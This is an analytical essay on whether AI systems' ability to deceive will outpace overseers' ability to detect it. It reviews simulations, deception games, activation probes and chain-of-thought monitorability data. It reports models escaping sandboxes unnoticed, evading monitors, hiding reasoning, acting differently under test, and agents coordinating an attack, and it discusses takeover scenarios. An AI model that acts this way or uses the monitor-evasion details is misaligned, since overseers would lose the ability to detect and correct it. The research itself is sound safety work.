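EleutherAI gives two reasons why evasion does not completely hide the increase. A new group of uncooperative AIs adds only a little to *e*, which automation has already made large. The group also has to operate for some time before it can develop new ways to avoid detection, and overseers may catch some of its misbehaviour in the meantime.

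A simple comparison with today's observed rate is therefore fairly informative:

| When developers compare | Runs that stay safe if the observed rate is no higher than today's | Runs that stay safe if it is higher |
|---|---|---|
| At parity | 60% | 29% |
| When AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

A low observed rate is good news but not proof that things are going well. For every safe run, EleutherAI found an unsafe one whose observed rate stayed indefinitely within two percentage points of the safe run's. An observed rate of about 2.5% could mean that 5% of labour is uncooperative and overseers observe half of it, or that nearly 40% is uncooperative and they observe only 7%. EleutherAI considers 7% implausibly low for today, but less extreme cases are within its range of estimates.

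Bad results are more conclusive than good ones. About a third of the runs were more than a percentage point away from every safe run by parity, and an observed rate of 20% means that the true rate is above 10%.

Johnston found that sudden failures are easier to see than gradual ones. The test used *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 becomes misaligned in one abrupt step. The simulation represents that step as a jump in leakage to 90%. The observed rate then shows a clear hump, because much of the new misbehaviour happens before evasion catches up. A smooth path to the same level of takeover produced no hump. But the hump appears only if the new AIs start misbehaving soon after they change, and the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn would wait before misbehaving.

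EleutherAI makes some predictions that could count against its account if they fail. If developers do not change their policies, observed misbehaviour should start to curve upward as AI does more of the work, because self-propagation will matter more. Researchers should also find misbehaviour spreading between models or from one session to another. The account also implies that better audits should find more misbehaviour in the same old model, because *m* improves while the model's *e* stays fixed. This already has some support, since Anthropic tended to find more misbehaviour when it applied newer versions of an automated audit to the same older models. A reader of the companion post pointed out that a more sensitive audit might also raise more false alarms, so a higher count may not mean more real misbehaviour.

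### Separate crossings for separate tasks and checks

A simpler reason to doubt a single crossing point is that skills are uneven, so each task has its own crossing point, and so does each way of checking it.

In one UK AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule-breaking by GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51% when it also read the agent's full reasoning. On the Elo scale, the overseer's lead fell from about 250 points to slightly below zero, although neither model had changed. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the drop, so the exact figures may not hold up. By contrast, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching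 its actions and outputs alone. An overseer therefore cannot assume that more evidence will always delay the crossing.

The difficulty of the task matters too. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes another UK AISI test, in which models tried to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, but the monitor detected almost every case that required the most complex actions. This makes sense, since a longer and more complicated escape gives the monitor more to detect. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which it refused to try.

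Even the rate of misbehaviour depends on where developers measure it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI studied whether six models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for an attack. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but gaps this large make it hard to justify using a single observed rate, as EleutherAI's simulation does.

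The different kinds of check may also weaken at different times. In a UK AISI report, Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, a model's reasoning text could become less informative while overseers still learn as much from its actions. Models might also start to store memories in a form that people cannot read, which would affect some investigations much more than others.

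Whether uneven skills help or hurt the overseer depends on whether a deceptive model must succeed on every task or can choose one. Suppose the overseer leads by 400 Elo points on one task, leads by 100 on a second and trails by 200 on a third. Its catch rates are 91%, 64% and 24%, with an average of 60%. If the model has to deceive the overseer on all three tasks, and the results are independent, it has about a 2.5% chance of success. If it can choose one task, it will choose the third and succeed 76% of the time. The average catch rate is above 50% in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the model's chance of success.

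### What an average leaves out

Johnston puts little weight on the simulation's outputs as predictions. The two quantities that matter most, leakage and self-propagation, are also among the hardest to measure. The simulation treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating because Johnston expects more of it to be in future, though very little is today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is self-propagating, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%, which is comfortably safe.

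Other simplifications make the results look better than they should. Overseers in the simulation never punish cooperative behaviour by mistake, so the simulation understates the harm strict monitoring can do. Uncooperative AIs only evade detection and never attack the people and AIs working against them, an assumption that would become less realistic as their share grew. On the other hand, developers never respond to bad news by slowing down or spending more on safety.

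A more serious problem is that an average share weights all labour equally. An uncooperative share of 2% could consist of many AIs that sometimes cheat on minor coding tasks, or it could include the AI that decides whether the next frontier model is safe to use. If ten positions each give one AI the power to do irreversible damage, and 2% of AIs are uncooperative and placed at random, there is about an 18% chance that at least one position goes to an uncooperative AI. A deceptive AI might also seek out these positions, which would raise the chance.

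An incident in July 2026 shows that the actions of a few agents can have large effects. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent set up the main channel through which about 1,200 of them communicated, and about 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. This also looks like misbehaviour spreading between sessions, as EleutherAI predicted. But the agent that set up the main channel may not have been essential, since others had created a less popular one a few hours earlier.

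Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Christiano thinks a group of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If that happened, the loss of control would be a definite event, even if the conditions for it had developed gradually.

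EleutherAI tested a milder version of this concern by letting leakage and self-propagation vary over time. The share of safe runs fell from 35% to 25% with moderate variation that included occasional large swings, and to 20% with strong variation. Temporary improvements add too little lasting safety to make up for the permanent damage that a temporary deterioration can do.

Johnston's companion post considers AIs that behave well almost all the time while waiting for a rare opportunity with high gains and little chance of being caught. Johnston argues that a strong cooperative majority would make such AIs much less dangerous. If they can sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research, they will struggle to stop everyone else from discovering a way to detect them. The majority can also put far more labour into looking for their methods, and would probably find them first. EleutherAI's *When AI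 builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a simpler guide to the simulation, adds that a deceptive AI would find it much harder to disguise how quickly misbehaviour spreads than to distort its observed rate.

This reply is fairly convincing for research, where several teams can make the same discovery and one act of sabotage rarely decides anything. It is weaker for a chain of checks, where a single overseer may decide whether the next model passes. Developers could require two AIs to approve each important decision. With ten such decisions and a 2% uncooperative share, the chance that both AIs are uncooperative for at least one of them would be only about 0.4%, provided they do not share faults.

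Johnston also assumes that developers start with a large cooperative majority and have some other good reason to believe they do. The proposed early warning system would help them keep that majority, but developers could not use it to determine whether they had one at the start.

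## Which skill grows faster

In EleutherAI's simulation, the contest between detection and evasion matters less than how often developers build faulty systems by accident. The contest matters more in a chain of checks, because deception eventually overtakes detection if it improves faster, however small the steps in the chain are. Researchers have tried to measure both skills by having language models play games in which one side hides something. The results conflict, partly because the games measure different things.

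### Four games with separate ratings

Engels and colleagues ran their four games in early 2025 and recorded how often each overseer beat each deceiver. No set of Elo ratings fits every pairing exactly, so they chose the set that made the observed results most probable.

The researchers also needed a measure of each model's general capability, so they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Scores ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. The slope for each role comes from plotting the models' ratings in that role against these scores.

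Engels and colleagues expected each skill to follow a curve with three parts. Let *g* be general capability, with the rise in skill starting at *g*₁ and ending at *g*₂:

- below *g*₁, skill = starting level
- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill = starting level + slope × (*g* − *g*₁)
- above *g*₂, skill = plateau

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" first tested its approach on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models all played about equally badly. Above a certain level of general capability, skill rose with capability until models found the perfect strategy, then levelled off. For the four oversight games, the paper kept a flat section in the curve of skill against capability only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

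The plateaus matter because the slopes apply only while both skills are still rising. An overseer could improve faster for years, reach its plateau first and then fall behind the AI.

| Game | Deception rating as models improve | Detection rating as models improve | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises more steeply | Detection |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | Detection |
| Wargames | Roughly flat | Rises | Detection |
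| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | Deception |

Mafia is probably the best evidence that detection grows faster, because both skills clearly improved and detection improved more. In Debate, two debaters defended opposite answers to a question for three rounds before a judge who could not see the source text. Stronger judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither side improved much. But the debaters' flat scores are weak evidence about deception, because both debaters counted as the deceiving side, and a more persuasive model would argue better for the true answer as well as the false one.

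Wargames took place at a fictional company close to building artificial general intelligence. One model played the company's AI, which tried to win trust and escape, and another played its monitor. In each of five simulated months, both listed their actions and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated what happened, then decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times. Stronger models escaped no more often than weaker ones, perhaps because all the models used similar strategies. The narrator's ability was also fixed, so it may have failed to reward better plans.

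### What improved in Backdoor Code

In Backdoor Code, the deceiver altered a working program from a set of 225 competition problems. The deceiver won if the altered program still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on an input the deceiver specified, and the overseer missed the change. The overseer judged each program five times and used the majority verdict.

Overseers started well ahead. Even the strongest deceivers did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Skill at deception rose faster from this low start, which seems to support the claim that it will eventually overtake skill at detection.

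However, the first two conditions don't depend on the overseer. When Engels and colleagues looked only at programs that met both, stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to get past the overseer. The stronger models were better at writing altered programs that worked, but not at hiding the alterations.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an overseer misses half of all working alterations, whichever model wrote them. A weak model that produces a working alteration 20% of the time wins 10% of its games, and a stronger model that produces one 80% of the time wins 40%. The stronger model's deception rating is about 310 points higher, even though it is no better at hiding its alterations. A later model that always produced a working alteration would win 50% and gain only another 70 points. After that, ratings would rise further only if models became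 better at concealment.

The first kind of improvement still matters to a real overseer, since an attack has to work to do damage. But current models rarely fail at programs this small, so most of that improvement has probably already happened. The steep slope in Backdoor Code is therefore a poor predictor of future growth.

### The opposite result in Among Us

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reached a different conclusion using a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without being identified. Players can call meetings, where they talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting both impostors or finishing their tasks. The researchers gave the models the rules and their roles but no examples of how to deceive.

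Eighteen models played 2,054 games of Among Us, with the seven seats in each game filled at random, so the average model played about 228 times as an impostor and 571 times as a crewmate. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully, were much better than the others at deception but no better at detection. Newer models also had higher deception ratings than older ones, with no similar trend for detection.

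Several features of the game could produce this result even if both skills were rising at the same rate. One is that teams mix different models. An impostor is one of two players on its side and a crewmate is one of five, so a crewmate has less influence on the outcome. Suppose a team's strength is the average of its members' strengths, and a new model is 100 points better than its rivals in both roles. It would raise a team of impostors by 50 points and a team of crewmates by only 20, so its deception rating would rise about two and a half times as much as its detection rating. In Mafia, Engels and colleagues had one model play all five villagers, which avoids this problem.

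Crewmates can also win by completing their tasks, without detecting anyone, so their "detection" rating partly measures how efficiently they move around the spaceship. According to the forum post that introduced *Among Us*, playing a crewmate well is generally a bit harder than playing an impostor well, and the post's chart adjusts for this. One commenter on the post suspected that the models had read many descriptions of how impostors usually lie, and suggested renaming the roles and the game to reduce this effect.

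The two studies also compared different kinds of progress. The four oversight games did not include dedicated reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, which learned to work through problems at length by reinforcement learning. Ordinary improvements may help detection more than deception, and reinforcement learning may do the opposite.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on small open models, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Rewarding a model only for winning did not reliably improve its play, because a win depends on many decisions by many players. Rewarding it for working out who was on which side helped much more. In the board game Avalon, one model's accuracy at this rose from about 55% to 78%, and three others improved by 6 to 11 percentage points.

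The models also learned to use evidence as it accumulated. In Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, training raised one model's score for identifying the wolves from 0.42 to 0.53 after the first day of discussion and from 0.34 to 0.75 after the third. Training could also make models better at influencing votes, but those gains depended more on what the researchers rewarded. Influence is not the same as deception, because honest players have to persuade people too. Still, the results count against the idea that reinforcement learning naturally favours deceivers, and suggest that it improves whatever developers reward.

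### Later games and newer models

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) is the closest to a replication. Ten models played 22 games, six of which had hidden roles. In those six, each model received one rating for playing in the hidden minority and another for playing in the majority trying to find it. One model filled every seat on a team, so teammates running other models could not distort its ratings.

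He and colleagues found that some models were better at deceiving and others at detecting, even within the same game. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions that hidden spies try to sabotage. The ratings of two of the models were:

| Model | Rating as the spies | Rating against the spies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1050 | 603 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1076 | 1296 |

Going from the weaker model to the stronger one adds 26 points of deception skill and 693 of detection skill, the opposite of the pattern in Among Us. But this comparison covers only two models in one game, with each model playing 27 rounds on each side, and GPT-5-mini did well partly by keeping spies off the teams it proposed. The smallest models were often no better than chance at voting for hidden opponents, so some of the gain may come from moving past the flat part of the detection curve. None of the ten models was a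 leading model by August 2026.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that detection rises steadily with general capability. In its four-player version of Mafia, a detective always learns who the mafioso is, and the mafioso always kills one of the two villagers. The surviving villager then has to decide which of the other two players to believe. Over 14,000 games with ten models, the best villager was Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model, which was right 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, was right 50.6% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Llama 3.1 8B often failed as the detective, never revealing what it knew in 69.9% of its games.

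Costa and Vicente also proposed a formula in which the villager's skill has an unusual role. Let *m* be how convincing the mafioso is, *d* how well the detective presents the truth and *v* how strongly the villager responds to the difference:

log-odds that the mafioso wins = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Raising the villager's responsiveness, *v*, from 1 to 2 cuts the mafioso's chance of winning from 27% to 12% if the detective is more convincing by one unit, but raises it from 73% to 88% if the mafioso is. In the second case, the villager is responding more strongly to misleading evidence. In the Elo formula, better detection always helps. The new formula's error on held-out results was 77% lower than that of a constant guess of 50%. If oversight works similarly, making overseers more capable will help only as long as the evidence they see favours the truth.

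Other studies compare deception with detection at only one point in time, so they cannot show how quickly either is growing. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who can inspect one player each night and a doctor who can protect one. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no declared winner. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was.

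About 72% of the statements that players flagged were deceptive by the speaker's own account, and players flagged about 48% of all the deceptive ones. But speakers labelled 69% of their statements deceptive, so random flags would have been correct almost as often. Even villagers labelled most of their own statements deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out, so these labels are a poor measure of lying.

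Agarwal and colleagues start from the hypothesis that deception scales faster than detection, but they do not test it by comparing weaker with stronger models. Watching a deceiver for longer seems to help the overseer. In their study, players' average suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% during a game, while their suspicion of villagers and the doctor barely changed.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) tested an automated detector on games of Mafia, 35 played by GPT-4o agents and 28 by humans. The detector was worse at identifying the mafia in the GPT-4o games. GPT-4o may have been the better deceiver, but its villagers may also have behaved more like its mafia than human villagers behave like theirs.

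Some newer frontier models have played Werewolf in public, but the leaderboard in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (January 2026) gives each model a single rating that combines deceiving and detecting deception. A company that already has the game records could calculate the two ratings separately, which would extend the comparison to stronger models with little extra work.

### A fixed monitor and stronger deceivers

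Researchers can also keep the overseer the same and change the deceiver. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had one model try to sell another a used car with a failing transmission. They told the seller about the fault and instructed it not to reveal it. A 2-billion-parameter monitor read the seller's reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer when it detected deception.

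The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each pairing and later checked 20 alerts for each kind of seller by hand. The last column multiplies the number of alerts by the share that were correct in this check:

| Buyer and seller | Alerts | Correct in the sample | Estimated correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B and Qwen 2B | 179 | 65% | 116 |
| Qwen 2B and Qwen 235B | 108 | 90% | 97 |
| Qwen 27B and Qwen 235B | 103 | 90% | 93 |
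| Qwen 235B and Qwen 235B | 83 | 90% | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95% | 91 |

The monitor flagged the small seller far more often than the large one, but much of the difference disappears after allowing for false alarms, which were common with the small seller because it sometimes became confused about its role. The same 235B seller triggered fewer alerts with a stronger buyer, perhaps because those negotiations ended sooner.

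Coffey and colleagues suggest that the larger seller may have been better at disguising its intentions, or that its longer reasoning may have overwhelmed the monitor. Either is possible, but they did not check how much deception the monitor missed, so fewer alerts could also mean less deception. Even a clear fall in the catch rate would show only that deception skill had risen. In a chain of checks the monitor would improve too, perhaps enough to keep up.

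The study shows that detection alone may not protect anyone, because a warning helps only if the recipient acts on it. With a 27B buyer and a 235B seller, warnings raised the buyer's walk-away rate from about 8% to 41%. But the 2B buyer, facing the same seller, still agreed to a deal in most negotiations.

### Looking inside larger models

All these overseers relied on what a model did, said or wrote in its reasoning. A probe can use the model's internal activations, and there is some evidence that these become easier to read as models grow.

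In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. For each model, they trained a probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes were about 50% accurate, no better than chance, for models with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy reached 70–80% for models with 7 billion or more, and over 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

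This could help overseers a great deal, because a probe's skill depends partly on the model it reads and so could improve with each new model even if the overseer did not. In the two-line model, that would make the detection slope steeper. But the evidence covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest ones. The smallest models were also worse at following instructions to argue for a false answer, so some of the improvement may come from clearer examples of deception, though Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions.

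Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried probes on Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect probe scores 100%. They trained the probes on other data, such as simple questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and then applied them to the game. The best probes scored above 95%.

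One probe scored 98% on speech without access to the player's reasoning. On all actions, most of which involved no speech, it scored 65% without the reasoning and 95% with it. The deception label nearly coincided with being an impostor, so a probe might succeed partly by detecting the role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso raised this possibility, and noticed that their probes sometimes reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

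A high AUROC does not guarantee a high catch rate, because an overseer also has to limit false alarms. Suppose scores for honest and deceptive examples follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 95%. An overseer that accepts false alarms on 10% of honest examples catches about 85% of deceptive ones. If it accepts only 1%, it catches about 50%, which is the catch rate at the crossing point.

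A probe also has to suit the kind of deception it is meant to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that, across 2,000 probes, the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Choosing the best single probe for every kind of deception raised AUROC by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 11 when the best probe for each kind was chosen with hindsight. Overseers who know what kind of deception to expect can therefore do much better, but a new model may deceive in a way that nobody has trained a probe to recognise.

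### What role-play can show

In nearly all of these experiments, the deceiver was following instructions or the rules of a game. Role-play of this kind is an imperfect test of the ability to deceive, and it doesn't test motive.

A model prompted to deceive may do it less well than one with its own motive. Developers train models to be honest, which could make some of them deceive half-heartedly. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that Engels and colleagues left it out. If each generation is more reluctant than the last, its deception rating will rise more slowly than its real skill, and the overseer will appear to be winning. A model playing Mafia also has to deceive whenever it is dealt the deceptive role, while a model with a long-term aim could wait for a task where the overseer is weak.

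The games make the overseer's job easier in one important respect, because villagers know that exactly one of the other players is lying. But villagers cannot search a player's past conversations, repeat a test or spend a week on an investigation, which makes the job harder. These differences affect the size of the overseer's lead more obviously than the slopes, but they could affect both.

When a model is instructed to deceive, a probe may detect traces of that instruction, or of the effort to play a part, rather than the deception itself. A model that acquired its aim during training would have no such instruction to detect. It might also tell the truth almost all the time, leaving nothing false in its activations for a probe to find.

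If a model prompted to deceive in role-play gets past an overseer, a model with similar abilities and its own motive probably could as well, and it might succeed even where the prompted model fails. Results that favour deception are therefore harder to dismiss than results that favour detection, as long as they measure concealment and not programming skill or the number of seats on a team.

### What would settle the question

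The better-designed comparisons weakly suggest that detection improves faster than deception. It did in Mafia, and Backdoor Code provides no evidence that stronger models hide their work better. But most of the models tested are weak by current standards, and none of the games closely resembles deciding whether a new frontier model is safe to use.

A more convincing experiment would use several generations of models from one developer. For each generation, researchers would train one copy to pursue a hidden aim and conceal it, and another to detect such aims, with equal effort on both. Every overseer would then check every deceiver, along with some honest models to reveal false alarms. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train their deceivers, but for most proprietary models only the companies that own them can do this. Those companies could also give the overseers the tools used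 in practice, including access to activations and old records.

Such an experiment would need a wide range of capability even more than a large number of games. The general scores in the four oversight games covered 274 points. If the deception slope were steeper than the detection slope by 0.1, the overseer would lose 27 Elo points over that range, lowering a catch rate of 50% to 46%. Researchers would need well over a thousand games at each end of the range to distinguish this drop from chance. Over 1,000 points of general capability, the catch rate would fall to 36%, and a few hundred games at each end would be plenty.

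If deception improved faster than detection on most kinds of audit, counting only attempts that would have worked, that would seriously weaken the small-steps argument. If detection improved at least as fast and showed no sign of levelling off before deception did, the argument's defenders would have the evidence they currently lack. If the result varied by kind of audit, that would favour the view that there is no single point at which deception overtakes detection.

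Even a clear result would apply only to the training methods that researchers had tested. Zhang and colleagues made small models much better at identifying hidden opponents by rewarding them for it, so how fast detection improves depends partly on what developers choose to train. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve general capability, and some of that capability will also help a deceiver. They may have to pay separately for much of the improvement in detection.

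## Whether the crossing can be located in advance

Developers who do not know the two growth rates could still track the gap between the skills. They would measure the share of each new model's deceptions that are caught by the overseer and tools they rely on, and estimate from the decline when that share will reach 50%. The measurement requires many attempts at deception that the testers already know about, because the overseer's verdicts alone do not show what it missed.

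The closest published figures probably come from UK AISI's simulated sandboxes. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, up from fewer than 15% for earlier models. The rate then fell to 32% for the newest model in the test, code-named DERWENT, although a line through the two earlier figures would have reached 50% almost immediately. Some attempts may have failed without raising an alarm, so subtracting these figures from 100% may not give the catch rate.

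Researchers also track properties that monitoring depends on, which might weaken before the catch rate falls. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. The clearest numbers are for how well models can control their reasoning text and how much they can work out without it.

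### Control over reasoning text

The CoT-Control test gives a model a problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction. A model that cannot follow an explicit instruction about its reasoning probably cannot disguise that reasoning either, so overseers want a low score.

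It was very low at first. OpenAI called this reassuring in March 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. At a length of 10,000 characters, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In one case GPT-5.2 broke an instruction to avoid the word "XOR", noticed its mistake and then used the word four more times. Control did not simply follow general capability, since The Decoder gives the highest score as 36.1%, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, puts the top score at about 15.4%.)

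Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported scores rising from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The scores cover only reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (very roughly 550 to 950 words), because longer reasoning is harder to control. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. UK AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

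So far, greater control has not made models much better at evading an overseer that sees both their reasoning and their actions. OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage alongside an ordinary coding task. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. But its evasion rate was close to zero when a monitor could also see its actions and the monitor's designers accepted many false alarms. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system did less well and sometimes failed to give the sabotage its most urgent rating.

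In OpenAI's ordinary tests, where nobody asked the models to hide anything, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, but its actions revealed more. Some of the increase in what actions revealed came from a test where Astra tried to conceal a violation and did it less well than Sol. An overseer that tracked only reasoning text would have missed that increase.

### Reasoning without written steps

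Reading a model's reasoning text can't reveal anything the model works out without writing it down. UK AISI measured how well models solve mathematics problems without written steps, grading each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

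*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a wider test of 37 task sets, including puzzles, science questions and code. It measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, Astra had probably already reached 15 to 40 minutes.

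Their estimate is rough because the test had too few long tasks to show where Astra would start to fail. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets. The standard calculation, which uses 31 of the sets, gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Without harder tasks, a test gives less precise estimates for more capable models, which are also the more worrying ones.

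The horizon also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. With the imaginary tasks included, Astra's horizon for succeeding 80% of the time was only about a minute and a half. A deceptive model that could not make a single mistake would therefore have much less unwritten reasoning to rely on than one would expect from the 19-minute figure.

Two readers of the post accepted roughly the same measurement but disagreed about how much thinking time would be dangerous. One argued that even four minutes of human thought is enough to wonder about escaping and to choose harmless-looking ways to investigate it. The other thought that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough to make long-term plans or evade good monitors, provided that the companies were moderately competent.

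### What is driving the trends

A forecast would be more trustworthy if researchers knew why these abilities are growing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) looks for causes at each stage of training. It finds that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower *perplexity*, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning text.

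Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers can measure perplexity before they train a model to reason at length, so it could give them an early indication of how much the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

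Reinforcement learning illustrates the risk of relying on known causes. The study behind the March scores found that reinforcement learning reduced control by a factor of more than ten. That result suggested that more reinforcement learning would keep control low, but control rose during Astra's training. OpenAI said in September that it was still investigating why, and that it was fairly confident it had not directly rewarded or penalised the reasoning text to any significant extent.

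Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but they call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. As one reason for caution, the Russian business magazine Инк reports that models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading monitors in separate tests.

The trend also depends on what developers choose to build. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model that reasons at length sometimes matched a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power, which gets expensive over millions of requests.

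Developers can also train for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output. Suppose a reader who has seen only the question thinks a safe and an unsafe answer are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text has supplied about 0.53 bits. The training improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. This is promising, but reasoning that lets a reader predict what a model will do may still leave out why.

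### From three scores to a date

The three control scores seem to show an ability taking off. The first increase is 14 percentage points and the second is 45. But percentages are a poor scale for extrapolation, because the same improvement in skill moves a score very little near 0% or 100% and a lot in the middle. *Log-odds* correct for this. If *p* is the share of texts a model controls, then:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

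| Model | Share controlled | Log-odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | −4.06 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | −1.65 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 0.44 | 2.1 |

On this scale, growth was nearly steady, slowing slightly. Elo ratings also use log-odds, but in different units, so these increases are like gaining about 420 and then 360 Elo points against an opponent that never improves. If the next model gained another 2.1 to 2.4 in log-odds, it would control between 93% and 95% of its reasoning texts.

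The same calculation done in March would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra's score. The rise from 0.2% for GPT-5.2 to 0.3% for GPT-5.4 is an increase of 0.4 in log-odds. Three more increases of that size would have brought GPT-6 Astra to about 1%, far below its actual 60.9%. The March scores were for longer texts, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in length seems unlikely to explain all of such a large error.

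The three later scores also do not give a rate per month, which depends on the time between releases. If the wait for Astra was twice as long as the wait for Sol, the increase per month fell by more than half. If the wait was half as long, the increase per month rose by about three-quarters. Releases also differ in how much computing power and new training data they used, so "one more model" is not a fixed unit either.

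Even a perfect forecast of control would not date the crossing, because nobody knows what level of control corresponds to a catch rate of 50%. The answer makes a large difference:

| If the crossing comes when a model controls | Further releases needed, at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 50% of its reasoning texts | None, since Astra is past it |
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 2.9 |

The crossing may not come at any of these levels. An overseer that relies mainly on actions might still detect deception by a model with complete control over its reasoning, while one that depends on reasoning text might already be missing it.

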